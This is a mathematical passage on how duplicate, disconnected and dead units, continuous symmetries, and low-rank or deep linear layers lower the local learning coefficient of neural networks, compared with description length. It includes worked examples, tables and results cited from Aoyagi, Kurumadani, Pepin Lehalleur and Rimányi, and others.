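The fourth power depends on a perfect fit. Fukumizu and colleagues computed the second derivatives of the training loss at a duplicated unit. The derivatives that involve δ are averages weighted by the network's remaining errors, so they vanish when there are no errors. If errors remain, some of these derivatives can be negative, so duplicating a unit can turn a minimum of the loss into a saddle point, from which training can lower the loss further.

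A duplicate can add more when the network has several outputs. If the two units' outgoing weight vectors point in different directions, changes to b and b′ no longer cancel at first order. All N differences then enter K quadratically, and the duplicate adds N/2.

For ReLU units, the result depends on whether there are data near the kink. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* lists ReLU units that fire on the same data points as a separate source of degeneracy. Both units are linear on those points, so with one output only the sum a·b + a′·b′ matters. If there is a gap in the data around the kink, the second unit adds nothing to λ. If the inputs vary continuously across the kink and the units have different thresholds, some inputs fall between the two kinks. The share of such inputs and the error on each are both proportional to the difference in thresholds,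 so K grows as the cube of that difference, and each such difference adds 1/3 to λ.

### When two networks compute the same function

Researchers studied which parameter settings give the same function before they applied learning coefficients to neural networks. Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out in 1990 that exchanging two hidden units, with all their weights, leaves the function unchanged. In a tanh network, reversing the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, including its bias, also leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if a tanh network with one hidden layer has no redundant unit, these exchanges and sign changes produce every other setting with the same number of units that computes its function. Věra Kůrková and Paul Kainen extended the result to a broader class of activation functions in 1994.

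Sussmann also classified the exceptions. A tanh network is reducible, meaning that fewer hidden units could compute the same function, exactly when at least one of the following holds:

- a unit's outgoing weights are all zero;
- a unit's incoming weights are all zero, so that its output is constant;
- two units have the same incoming weights and bias;
- two units have the same incoming weights and bias except for a reversed sign.

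Fukumizu connected such redundancies with singular statistics in the 1990s. In 2000, he and Shun-ichi Amari described the ways to add a unit to a network without changing the function it computes: add a unit with no outgoing weight, add a constant unit, or split an existing unit in two.

*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) describes the complete set of equivalent parameter settings for reducible networks, which earlier work had left out. Its algorithm brings every network into a standard form. It sets the incoming weights of disconnected units to zero, moves the output of constant units into the output bias, and merges duplicates by adding or subtracting their outgoing weights, then makes the signs uniform and sorts the remaining units. Two networks compute the same function exactly when they have the same standard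 form.

He mainly studies networks with one input, one output and a bias in every unit. In these networks, each of the three ways to add a unit adds 1/2 to λ. A disconnected unit has one outgoing weight to keep at zero. A constant unit has one incoming weight to keep at zero, since the output bias can absorb the constant. A duplicate unit has two differences from the original to keep at zero, one in the incoming weight and one in the bias, and each adds 1/4.

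Reducible settings have volume zero in parameter space, so a randomly chosen network is almost never reducible. But near-perfect settings are more plentiful around reducible solutions than around irreducible ones. Farrugia-Roberts also considers reducible networks worth studying because training does not choose parameters at random and may favour simpler networks.

He also proves that if a network is reducible, any two equivalent parameter settings are connected by a path of straight segments along which the function does not change. Seven segments are enough if at least half of the units are unnecessary. The local learning coefficient, however, can change along the path. For example, if a tanh unit with ten inputs, one output and no bias is duplicated, one can shift its outgoing weight to its twin until none is left, and then change its incoming weights, all without changing the function.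 This reduces the unit's contribution to λ from 5/2 to 1/2, so the posterior odds in favour of the disconnected version grow like n². Parameter settings that compute the same function f can therefore have different local learning coefficients, although they share the same Kolmogorov complexity C(f).

### Symmetries that every network has

Networks without redundant units also have exchange and sign-change symmetries, but these don't lower λ. Twenty different hidden units can be ordered in 20! ways, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. This multiplies the volume of good solutions by a number that doesn't depend on ε, so the exponent stays the same. The saving is at most about 61 bits, however much data there is. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point for any finite group of symmetries, because such a group maps a setting to finitely many others and creates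 no flat direction.

Continuous symmetries lower λ. A ReLU unit has one because max(0, rz) = r·max(0, z) for every positive r, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by r and dividing its outgoing weights by r leaves the function unchanged. As r varies, the parameters move along a curve of perfect solutions. A useful ReLU unit with N inputs and M outputs therefore normally uses only N + M of its N + M + 1 parameters. With ten inputs and five outputs, it contributes 7.5 to λ instead of 8. According to Levine, λ is below half the number of parameters whenever the perfect solutions form a set of positive dimension, such as a curve or a surface.

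Rescaling gives no further reduction for a dead unit, because all of its parameters are already free. It also gives none for a disconnected unit, whose outgoing weights are zero and stay zero when divided by r. Rescaling therefore changes only that unit's incoming weights, which are already counted as free.

Varadarajan and colleagues study a larger continuous symmetry in attention layers, which use the product of two weight matrices to determine which parts of the input to combine. If both matrices have d rows and k columns, multiplying the first by any invertible k × k matrix and adjusting the second to compensate leaves the product unchanged, which gives k² free directions. When both matrices have full rank and every change in their product is detectable from the data, λ is (2dk − k²)/2 instead of dk.

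Graziani proves a general result of this kind for networks whose nonlinear function is a power, such as z² or z³. He calls a parameter setting good if the only directions that leave the network's function unchanged to first order come from continuous symmetries, such as rescalings. If all the perfect solutions are good, λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the symmetry group.

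λ is smaller if a solution in the interior of the parameter region has further directions with no first-order effect, even when the network has no disconnected or duplicate units. Suppose q directions remain after removing the symmetries, and only r of them change the function to first order. Each of those r directions contributes 1/2 and each of the others at most 1/4, like the differences between duplicated tanh units, so λ is at most (q + r)/4.

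## A hundred unneeded units in one layer

A hundred redundant tanh units in one layer, each with one input and one output, together add only 5 to λ, because units in the same layer can cancel one another's output. One such unit on its own adds 1/2, so a hundred would add 50 if the increases simply summed.

The simplest example is a network without biases whose correct output is always zero, so that all H hidden units are redundant. If unit i has incoming weight bᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ, the network's output is

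a₁·tanh(b₁x) + … + a_H·tanh(b_H x).

The Taylor series of tanh, which expresses the function as a sum of powers, has only odd powers:

tanh(z) = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …

Collecting the powers of x turns the output into

S₁·x − S₃·x³/3 + 2S₅·x⁵/15 − …, where S_j = a₁b₁^j + … + a_H b_H^j.

If the inputs vary continuously, different powers of x can't cancel each other. K therefore behaves like S₁² + S₃² + S₅² + … near the point where all the weights are zero. The weights affect the loss only through these sums, so a change in one unit can offset a change in another.

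### A shopping rule for redundant units

Kurumadani's upper bound covers any number of redundant units at the point where all their weights are zero. The paper restates the bound as a shopping problem. The shopper's budget is the number of incoming weights of the redundant units, and the shopper wants at most as many goods as those units have outgoing weights. The goods are the terms in the Taylor series of the nonlinear activation function σ, and the price of each is its degree, so the z³ term costs 3. The shopper buys the cheapest goods first, stopping when the budget runs out or the wanted number is reached, and can buy a fraction of the last item. The number of goods bought is an upper bound on what the redundant units add to 2λ, the effective parameter count.

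For a hundred tanh units with one input and one output, the upper bound on λ is half the number of consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, that can be added without exceeding 100. The first ten add up to exactly 100, so λ is at most 5.

For other values of H, let k be the whole part of √H. The first k odd numbers add up to k², and the remaining H − k² buys a fraction of the next item, which costs 2k + 1. This gives 2λ = k + (H − k²)/(2k + 1), or

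λ = (H + k² + k) / (4k + 2).

Here the bound is exact. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, had already proved a formula for networks with one input, and it gives the same values for tanh. Aoyagi (2019), in *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection*, also gives the multiplicity, which is 2 when H is a perfect square and 1 otherwise. A theorem in the 2019 paper implies that no other perfect solution has a smaller coefficient than the all-zero point, so these are the coefficients of the whole model.

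| Redundant tanh units H | Half of all parameters | Half of the outgoing weights | λ | λ in bits at a million data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 9 | 9 | 9/2 | 3/2 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 100 |

The hundred units have 200 parameters. Counting one half for each parameter gives a coefficient of 100, or 1,993 bits at a million data points. Holding only the 100 outgoing weights at zero gives a coefficient of 50, or 997 bits. The correct coefficient is 5, or 100 bits.

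With more inputs and outputs the saving is smaller, because there are more terms of low degree. Each odd degree has one term for each output and each product of inputs of that degree. With two inputs, for instance, the products of degree 3 are x₁³, x₁²x₂, x₁x₂² and x₂³. λ is at most half the number of terms that can be chosen, lowest degree first, before their degrees add up to more than the number of input weights or their count exceeds the number of output weights. A hundred redundant tanh units with ten inputs and five outputs have 1,000 input weights and 500 output weights. There are 50 terms of degree 1 and 1,100 of degree 3. Choosing all 50 of degree 1 leaves 950, which is enough for about 317 of degree 3. That makes about 367 terms, so λ is at most about 183. Counting 5/2 for each unit separately would give 250.

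### Why the incoming weights act as a budget

Estimating the volume of good settings directly gives the same number. Take the hundred units with one input and one output, and suppose every incoming weight lies between −t and t, for some t below 1. This restriction keeps a fraction t^100 of the possible settings of the incoming weights. S_j then has size t^j, up to constant factors.

For K to be at most ε, each sum has to be smaller than about √ε. Choose t so that t^21 is below √ε and t^19 is above it. The sums from S₂₁ onwards are then small enough whatever the outgoing weights are. That leaves the ten sums S₁, S₃, …, S₁₉, and the outgoing weights must balance so that each of these is small. For S_j, this keeps a fraction √ε/t^j of the possibilities. The ten conditions together keep

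(√ε)^10 / t^(1+3+…+19) = ε^5 / t^100.

Multiplying by the t^100 from the incoming weights leaves ε^5, so λ = 5. Making the incoming weights smaller reduces their volume but makes every remaining condition easier to satisfy, and here the two effects cancel exactly. All suitable values of t therefore contribute equally to the total volume, which produces the extra logarithmic factor.

At ε = 0.000001, t can be anywhere between about 0.70 and 0.72, so the incoming weights only have to be small enough to make the high powers in the Taylor series negligible. The hundred units can then produce only ten functions that are detectable from the data, and ten conditions on the outgoing weights are enough to cancel them.

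The 100 bits in the table are the leading term, λ log₂ n. The actual number at a million data points is smaller because the estimate ignored the coefficients of the Taylor series, which shrink quickly. The coefficient of z^19 is about 0.0002. If weights and inputs lie between −1 and 1, this term is usually too small to detect with a million data points, even if nothing else restricts the weights. The full rate of 5 bits per doubling of the data appears only with far more data.

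### When the bound is exact

Kurumadani's proof examines only part of the neighbourhood of the all-zero point, namely the part where the conditions on the outgoing weights are independent of one another. The bound is exact if they are independent for every choice of incoming weights other than all zeros. For three tanh units with one input, independence means that

b₁b₂b₃(b₁² − b₂²)(b₂² − b₃²)(b₃² − b₁²)

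is not zero. The product vanishes when one incoming weight is zero or when two are equal up to sign, so the test already fails for two or more tanh units. For these, we know that the bound is exact only from Aoyagi's separate proof.

With several inputs, the true value of λ can be lower than the rule's bound. Take two redundant tanh units with two inputs and two outputs. They have four incoming and four outgoing weights, and the network function has four first-order coefficients, so the rule gives λ ≤ 2. Aoyagi's 2019 paper has exact formulas for up to four hidden units, which give 5/3 in this case. The rule doesn't account for settings in which the two units' incoming weight vectors are nearly parallel. The units then produce almost the same function, so their outputs can cancel with less precise weights. The bound of 183 for ten inputs and five outputs may therefore also be too high.

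The rule also assumes that the data can distinguish all the powers of x involved. The output for −x is minus the output for x, so if the inputs took only three different nonzero sizes, K would depend on only three output values. Three conditions would then be enough, and λ could not exceed 3/2 however many redundant units there were.

The learning coefficient is known exactly only for special models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm that computes it for every polynomial K in two parameters. This covers one redundant unit with one input, one output and a polynomial activation function.

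### Groups of units in place of separate blocks

A programmer can change two blocks of padding in a program independently. Disconnected units are similarly independent, since each unit's incoming weights can change freely while its outgoing weights stay at zero. But the unneeded units are disconnected in only some of the perfect solutions, and these aren't the most common ones.

A theorem in Aoyagi's 2008 paper groups the units of a tanh network that have the same incoming weights, up to sign. The learning coefficients of different groups add up, but a group's coefficient is not the sum of its units' individual coefficients. A hundred disconnected units with one input, one output and incoming weights of different nonzero sizes form a hundred groups. Each contributes 1/2, for a total of 50. At the all-zero point, the same units form one group, which contributes 5. The network computes the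 same function in both cases, but the posterior odds in favour of the all-zero neighbourhood grow like n^45.

If the network also needs some units, the redundant ones can duplicate a needed unit. With one input and one output, the first 1/2 added to λ then takes two duplicates, the next 1/2 takes three more, the next four more, and so on. The sequence starts at two because adjusting the needed unit cancels the first-order effect. A single duplicate therefore adds 1/4 to λ, as before. By Kurumadani's comparison, duplicates of one unit add no more to λ than units near zero for up to nine redundant units, but they add more beyond nine. A hundred duplicates would add about 6.4.

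The amount a redundant unit adds to the learning coefficient therefore depends on how many there already are. Near zero, the first tanh unit adds 1/2, or 10 bits at a million data points, while the hundred-and-first adds 1/42, or about half a bit. The total still grows without limit, roughly like √H/2, so a million redundant units would add 500. In a program, by contrast, the number of bits needed to mark off padding doesn't depend on how much padding there is.

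The free directions in parameter space are combinations of weights from many units, so it is also impossible to say which individual parameters are free. The hundred units have an effective parameter count of 10, but no particular ten of their 200 weights are the used ones. At a typical good setting near zero, changing a single outgoing weight alters S₁ and raises the loss unless other outgoing weights change to compensate.

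### Other activation functions

The choice of activation function changes λ even when the numbers of units and weights stay the same. The table gives λ for a hundred redundant units with different activation functions, one input, one output and no biases, where the correct output is again zero. Swish is z/(1 + e^(−z)). GELU is z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Both are smooth functions similar to ReLU.

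| Activation function | Degrees in the Taylor series | Goods bought for 100 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^z − 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| Swish, GELU | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | 10.45 | at most 5.2 |
| tanh, sine, arctangent | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 10 | 5 |
| z² | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

With more low-degree terms, the units can produce more functions using small incoming weights, so they must satisfy more conditions. A polynomial has finitely many terms, so the number of these functions is limited. With the single power z², the output is S₂·x², and the hundred units together must satisfy one condition, S₂ = 0.

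When the activation function is a power z^r, the rule is exact. Each of the first r units adds 1/(2r), the value Graziani also found for one unit. Together they add 1/2, and further units add nothing. Kurumadani's rule covers polynomial activation functions only when the correct output is zero.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues computed exact coefficients for polynomial networks that reuse the same weights in several layers, and found that λ can fall as the number of layers grows.

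### ReLU units

ReLU has no Taylor series at zero because it has a kink there, so the shopping rule doesn't apply. Aoyagi's 2025 paper has a theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The theorem assumes that the hidden units have biases, the output noise is Gaussian, the network can represent the truth, and the prior is positive at the solution.

To apply the theorem, we first delete all dead units, then group the remaining units by the part of the input space where they are active. On that part, ReLU passes its input on unchanged, so each group computes a linear function. We treat each group as a linear network with N + 1 inputs, where the extra input stands for the bias, and add up the groups' coefficients. A useful unit with ten inputs and five outputs forms its own group and contributes 15/2, the value found earlier by allowing for rescaling.

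Suppose that a hundred redundant units with one input and one output are active on every input. If unit i has bias cᵢ, their combined output is

(a₁b₁ + … + a₁₀₀b₁₀₀)·x + (a₁c₁ + … + a₁₀₀c₁₀₀).

It is zero when both sums are zero, so λ = 1. Two units already give this value, and the other 98 add nothing to it. With ten inputs and five outputs, the group has eleven sums for each output, or 55 in all, so λ = 27.5.

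A group counts as a linear network only if its units stay active on the same inputs when the parameters change slightly. Otherwise, differences between the units' thresholds also add to λ, as they do for duplicated ReLU units.

The coefficient of 1 for a hundred active units is consistent with a dead unit adding nothing, because the theorem deletes dead units before it forms the groups. If all hundred units are dead, no groups remain, so the units add nothing. A tanh unit is never dead in this sense, because no region of parameter settings keeps it off.

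For ReLU units, the result depends on whether they have a bias. Without one, and with a single input that takes both signs, units with positive incoming weights are active on positive inputs and units with negative incoming weights are active on negative inputs, so no unit with a nonzero incoming weight is dead. A hundred such units form two groups, each with one sum that must stay at zero. Together they add 1 to λ, or 1/2 if all the incoming weights have the same sign.

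Dead units behave like separate blocks of padding, because each unit's parameters can all vary within its dead region regardless of the other units. With one input, and all parameters and inputs between −1 and 1, each dead unit takes 2 bits, so a hundred redundant units take at most 200 bits, however much data there is. λ is 0 for the dead units and 5 for the tanh units, but it describes only how the number of bits grows with n. At a million data points, the 200-bit limit is still higher than the 100 bits in the tanh table.

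When the inputs are bounded, Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound on λ is half the number of parameters in the network that generated the data. Surplus units and layers in the larger network do not increase this bound.

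## A weight matrix of lower rank than its shape allows

A layer can have more parameters than it needs even when all of its units are active, if their outputs always vary together. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A 10 × 10 matrix of rank 1 turns every input into a multiple of one fixed vector. It is the product of a column of ten numbers and a row of ten numbers. Doubling the column and halving the row leaves the matrix unchanged, so 19 numbers are enough to specify all 100 entries.

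A matrix with M rows, N columns and rank R can be written as the product of an M × R matrix and an R × N matrix. These two factors have R(M + N) entries, but R² of them are redundant, because inserting any invertible R × R matrix and its inverse between the factors leaves the product unchanged. That leaves R(M + N − R) independent parameters.

Suppose a network's output is Wx, where W is a 10 × 10 matrix, and the correct output is Tx. K is then half the average squared length of (W − T)x. As long as no input is a linear combination of the others, any change to W from T raises K quadratically, so all 100 entries are used and λ is 50, whatever the rank of T. If T has rank 1, one can move from it to other rank-1 matrices in 19 independent directions, but this does not mean that W has 19 used parameters and 81 free ones, because those other matrices compute different functions, as does every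 other matrix near T.

The free parameters are in the neighbouring layers. Suppose a matrix B maps the inputs to ten hidden units and a matrix A maps those units to ten outputs. If B has rank 1, the hidden activity stays on a line. A's effect on the other nine directions doesn't change the output, which frees 90 of its 100 parameters. Likewise, if A has rank 1, it maps nine hidden directions to zero, and B can produce any activity in them. But if A's output depends on the directions in which B produces no activity, B has to hold the activity there at zero. This takes increasing precision as the data grow, as does holding a disconnected unit's outgoing weights at zero.

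### Two linear layers

The simplest network in which both effects occur has no nonlinear function and computes ABx. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression. Let R be the rank of the correct matrix. If λ depended only on how many numbers specify that matrix, it would be

R(M + N − R)/2,

which we can call the rank count. Aoyagi and Watanabe found the exact coefficient in 2005, and Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, restates it. In the main case, N + R ≤ M + H, M + R ≤ N + H and H + R ≤ M + N. Writing h for H + R, the coefficient is then

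λ = (2hM + 2hN + 2MN − h² − M² − N²)/8.

If M + N + H + R is odd, λ is larger by 1/8 and the multiplicity is 2. Three other cases cover the remaining shapes:

- If M + H < N + R, then λ = (HM − HR + NR)/2.
- If N + H < M + R, then λ = (HN − HR + MR)/2.
- If M + N < H + R, then λ = MN/2.

With ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, the main case applies at every rank R, and the formula becomes (10 + R)(30 − R)/8, plus 1/8 when R is odd.

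| True rank R | Rank count | λ | Rank count in bits at a million data points | λ in bits at a million data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 0 | 747 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 40 | 189 | 797 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 47 | 747 | 937 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 997 | 997 |

λ is at most 50, while half the total of 200 parameters is 100. λ also falls as the rank falls, as a measure of simplicity should. But going from rank 10 to rank 1 lowers λ by only 10, about a quarter of the 40.5 drop in the rank count.

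The hidden layer's spare width causes the difference. A network with a single hidden unit can compute the same rank-1 matrix, and its λ is 9.5, equal to the rank count. Adding hidden units raises λ for this function to 14 with two units, 25.5 with five, 40 with ten, and 50 with 18 or more, which is the coefficient of a single 10 × 10 matrix. With 19 or more hidden units, λ is 50 for every rank, so the preference for low rank disappears.

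### The equations that spare dimensions must satisfy

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, show that in linear networks of any depth, λ is half the codimension of the set of perfect solutions, where the codimension is the number of independent equations the parameters must satisfy. They call these networks "mildly singular" because for other models half the codimension is only an upper limit on λ, as K = w⁴ illustrates.

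Their results also split the codimension into two parts. The first is R(M + N − R), the number of equations that fix the correct matrix. The second comes from a smaller network with N − R inputs, H − R hidden units and M − R outputs, whose correct output is zero. In the example with R = 1, the first part contributes 9.5 to λ and the second contributes 30.5.

The second part is easiest to work out for R = 0, where AB must be zero. Setting A to zero, which disconnects all ten units, takes 100 equations and gives λ = 50. λ is lower if B's outputs all lie in a five-dimensional subspace of the hidden space and A maps exactly that subspace to zero. Confining B's outputs to the subspace takes 50 equations, and making A map it to zero takes another 50. But any five-dimensional subspace will do, so the 5 × 5 = 25 numbers that specify it are free. That leaves 75 equations, so λ = 37.5.

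If B writes into j dimensions, the same calculation gives 100 − j(10 − j) equations, which is smallest at j = 5. Kurumadani's upper bound does not include this reduction and stays at 50. With nine spare dimensions, j = 4 and j = 5 both give 61 equations, which gives the 30.5 above.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list all the solutions for two 2 × 2 matrices whose product is zero. Either matrix can be zero, which takes four equations, or both can have rank at most 1, with the second mapping the first's output to zero. The latter takes only three equations, so λ is 3/2. Two redundant tanh units with two inputs and two outputs add slightly more to λ, 5/3, because their higher-order terms also have to cancel.

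Curvature can be a misleading guide to λ here. Among the perfect solutions of the 10-10-10 network with R = 1, those with the smallest total squared weight have both A and B of rank 1, so a penalty on large weights pushes training towards them. At such a solution the matrix of second derivatives has rank 19. Half of that is 9.5, which equals the rank count, but λ is 40. After a suitable change of coordinates, 19 of the 200 parameters affect the loss quadratically and 19 have no effect on it. The other 162 affect the loss through products of one parameter from A and one from B, and these products contribute nothing to the second derivatives at that point.

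### Deeper linear networks

In 2024 Aoyagi extended the formula to linear networks of any depth. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, restate the theorem. It starts by subtracting R from the width of every layer, including the inputs and outputs, to get the spare widths. It then selects ℓ + 1 of the narrowest layers. Their spare widths have a sum S such that S/ℓ is at least as large as every selected spare width and smaller than every other. If Q is the sum of the squares of the selected spare widths, and a is the remainder when S is divided by ℓ, the theorem is equivalent to

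λ = R(M + N − R)/2 + (S²/ℓ − Q + a(ℓ − a)/ℓ)/4.

Hidden layers outside the selection have no effect on λ, however wide they are.

When all layers have width 10 and the correct output is zero, counting equations gives the same result. The network must reduce ten dimensions to none, and a layer that receives j dimensions and passes on i of them must have weights that satisfy (10 − i)(j − i) equations. One matrix that goes from ten to zero needs 10 × 10 = 100. Two matrices, from ten to five and from five to zero, need 25 + 50 = 75. Ten matrices that each remove one dimension need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, so λ is half of that, 27.5. More layers don't reduce this number, because a layer can't remove a fraction of a dimension.

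| Weight matrices | Parameters | λ for R = 0 | λ for R = 1 | λ for R = 5 | λ for R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 37.5 | 40 | 47 | 50 |
| 3 | 300 | 33.5 | 36.5 | 46 | 50 |
| 5 | 500 | 30 | 34 | 45 | 50 |
| 10 or more | 1,000 or more | 27.5 | 32 | 45 | 50 |
| Rank count | | 0 | 9.5 | 37.5 | 50 |

Depth therefore strengthens the preference for low rank, but λ always stays above the rank count. Even in a very deep network, λ for a rank-1 matrix is 32, more than three times the rank count of 9.5. Furman and Lau calculated λ for random linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and widths of 100 to 2,000, and found that it decreased with depth even though the number of parameters grew.

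Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove that when the correct output is zero, reordering the layer widths does not change the codimension. Networks with widths 2-4-2 and 2-2-4 have 16 and 12 parameters, but λ is 2 for both.

Furman and Lau also tracked λ during training. Gradient descent from small initial weights takes a linear network past a series of saddle points, and the matrix the network computes has higher rank at each one. Their estimate of λ rose each time the loss dropped. The standard estimator applies at a minimum of the loss, so they had to modify it. The experiment therefore supports the link between λ and rank but does not test the exact values in the table.

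### Storing the matrix as two thin factors

An engineer can compress a low-rank matrix by storing its two thin factors. For a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 1, this takes 19 numbers. At the precision that a million data points can support, about 10 bits each, the numbers take 189 bits, and recording the rank takes up to four more. The length of this description depends on the rank count, whereas λ gives 797 bits for the same matrix in the 10-10-10 network.

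The gap widens with size. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10 has a rank count of 9,950. When a two-layer linear network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 outputs computes the same matrix, λ is 377,487.5, about 38 times as large.

A stored file records the rank once and omits the missing dimensions entirely. The number of bits needed to record the rank doesn't depend on the amount of data, and the same is true of the marker that separates padding from live code. A network of fixed width still contains the spare dimensions, and they have to cancel. For rank 1 in the 10-10-10 network, this means satisfying 61 equations more precisely as the data grows, which takes 30.5 extra bits each time the number of data points doubles.

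A different prior would remove this excess. Suppose the learner draws the number of hidden units H uniformly from 0 to 10, then draws the weights. For a rank-1 matrix and enough data, networks with H = 1 dominate the evidence. Apart from the loss term, the free energy is then about 9.5 log n plus a constant that includes log 11 for the choice of H. Bayesian learning can therefore reproduce the description length of the thin factors, but only if the prior includes networks of the right width.

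A rank-1 function has λ = 9.5, 32, 40 or 50, depending on the network that computes it. Changing the architecture therefore changes λ log n by an amount that grows with the amount of data, whereas in the padded-program case, changing the programming language changes description lengths by at most a constant.

Furman and Lau construct a model in which the two measures even rank functions in opposite orders. It has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and outputs

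w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity has a far shorter program. But λ is 1/2 for f₁, at w = 1, and only 1/16 for f₂, at w = 0, because near zero K grows like w¹⁶. They concede that the example feels contrived, since w only interpolates between two given functions, whereas the weights of a real network define its computation. In the linear networks above, a lower rank never has a higher λ, so the orders do not conflict.

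### Layers with nonlinear units

With a nonlinear function between the two matrices, the rank of the weights no longer determines the number of directions in the hidden activity, so finding free parameters requires examining the activity itself. For example, ten tanh units with a single input have an incoming weight matrix of rank 1 if their weights bᵢ are nonzero and differ in magnitude. Yet their outputs tanh(bᵢx) are linearly independent functions of x, so the activity spans all ten dimensions and every outgoing weight is used.

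*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how linear dependence among activations frees parameters in fully connected networks. If the outputs of a layer's units satisfy a linear relation on all the data, one direction of the hidden space is never active. This frees one parameter for each unit in the next layer. If the activity of 100 units spans only 60 dimensions and the next layer has 50 units, 40 × 50 = 2,000 parameters are free.

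Real activity rarely satisfies such relations exactly, so the paper suggests choosing a tolerance ε and treating a direction as unused if the root-mean-square activity along it is below √ε. With ε = 1/n and n = 1,000,000 data points, the threshold is 0.001.

As with dead units, the freedom depends on the data, because a new input might produce activity in a direction that had none before, and the free weights would then affect the output. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reduces this risk. The data doesn't constrain the free weights, so the penalty drives them to zero, and the next layer stops responding to that direction.

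The counterpart on the writing side concerns gradients with respect to each unit's input, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. These gradients describe how small changes in the sums affect the network's output. If some combination of changes has no first-order effect on the output for any data point, the matrix of second derivatives has one zero eigenvalue for each incoming connection. According to the paper, the corresponding directions may not be completely free, since higher-order terms can still raise the loss.

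Directions with zero eigenvalues may or may not be free, as two kinds of redundant unit show. The gradient for a disconnected unit is zero, which gives N zero eigenvalues, and its N incoming weights are free. For a duplicated tanh unit with one output, raising one copy's input sum and lowering the other's in the right proportion has no first-order effect, so there are again N zero eigenvalues. But these N directions are not free, and together they add N/4 to λ.

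ReLU units that fire on exactly the same data points, which the paper calls synchronised, act together as a linear layer, as in Aoyagi's theorem for ReLU networks. We can therefore mix g such units with an invertible g × g matrix and undo the mixing in the outgoing weights, provided the matrix keeps the firing pattern unchanged. Non-negative entries ensure this. When the weights have full rank, mixing gives g² free directions, while rescaling the units one by one gives g.

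With ten inputs, five outputs and biases, three useful ReLU units that fire on different data use 45 of their 48 parameters, so they contribute 22.5 to λ. If they are synchronised, they use only 39 parameters and contribute 19.5. This assumes that small changes in the weights don't move any data point across a unit's threshold. If the group's matrix is below full rank, the g² directions partly overlap with those already free because of silent activity, so adding the two counts would overstate the degeneracy.

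Attention heads can be synchronised too. A head gathers information from different positions in a text, in proportions called its attention pattern, and passes it through its value and output matrices. If these matrices have full rank and the head has an internal width of 64, mixing gives 64² = 4,096 free directions. Two heads with different patterns have 8,192 in total, but two heads with the same pattern work like one head of width 128 and have 128² = 16,384.

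### Networks with polynomial units

A polynomial activation function limits the number of used parameters by limiting the functions that the network can compute. Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025), in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, studied networks with one hidden layer, one output and no biases. A teacher network with random weights generates the correct outputs, and a student network of the same shape has matching weights. They take the rank of the student's matrix of second derivatives as its effective number of parameters. At randomly chosen weights, this rank normally stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood. The solution is then minimally singular, and the rank equals twice the solution's local learning coefficient.

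For linear units the rank is N, out of H(N + 1) parameters, which agrees with Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula. A matrix with one output can't have a rank above 1, so a teacher with a nonzero output already has the highest possible rank, and spare hidden units add nothing.

For the activation function z + cz², the network's output is a quadratic function of its inputs. Such a function has N linear and N(N + 1)/2 quadratic coefficients, 65 in total for ten inputs. Couto and colleagues prove a formula for the rank that is equivalent to

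H(N + 1) − H(H − 1)/2 for H ≤ N,

and stays at N + N(N + 1)/2 for larger H. With ten inputs, one hidden unit has 11 effective parameters, five have 45 and ten have 65. A hundred hidden units also have 65, although the network then has 1,100 parameters.

For a polynomial of degree p, they give an upper bound by counting the coefficients, apart from the constant term, that a polynomial of that degree in N inputs can have. With ten inputs, the bound is 285 for degree 3 and 3,002 for degree 5. The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units, so most parameters are redundant in a sufficiently wide network.

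They also tested the error function, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh. Numerically, the matrix always had full rank, so none of the H(N + 1) parameters was redundant. This fits Sussmann's result that in a tanh network with no redundant units, only exchanges and sign changes preserve the function. But most of the eigenvalues were close to zero and moved closer as the networks grew. Only H of them, equal to the number of outgoing weights, formed a separate group away from zero. A direction with very small curvature counts fully towards λ, but the data begin to constrain it only when n is large enough for its effect on the loss to exceed about 1/n.

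## A small network or a stored program inside a larger network

Computers store weights with finite precision. If each weight can take only Q values, we can count the settings that compute a given function as we count padded files, without a tolerance ε. With Q = 256, each weight is a string of 8 bits, and a network with 1,000 weights has 256^1000 possible settings.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, count the settings in which a wide network, the student, computes the same function as a narrow one, the teacher. Both networks have the same number of layers and output a yes-or-no label. Each weight in either network can take the same Q values, including zero, so it has q = log₂ Q bits. All settings of the student have the same prior probability, and p is the probability that a randomly drawn student computes the teacher's function.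 The function therefore takes −log₂ p bits in the student's architecture.

### Which surplus weights must be zero

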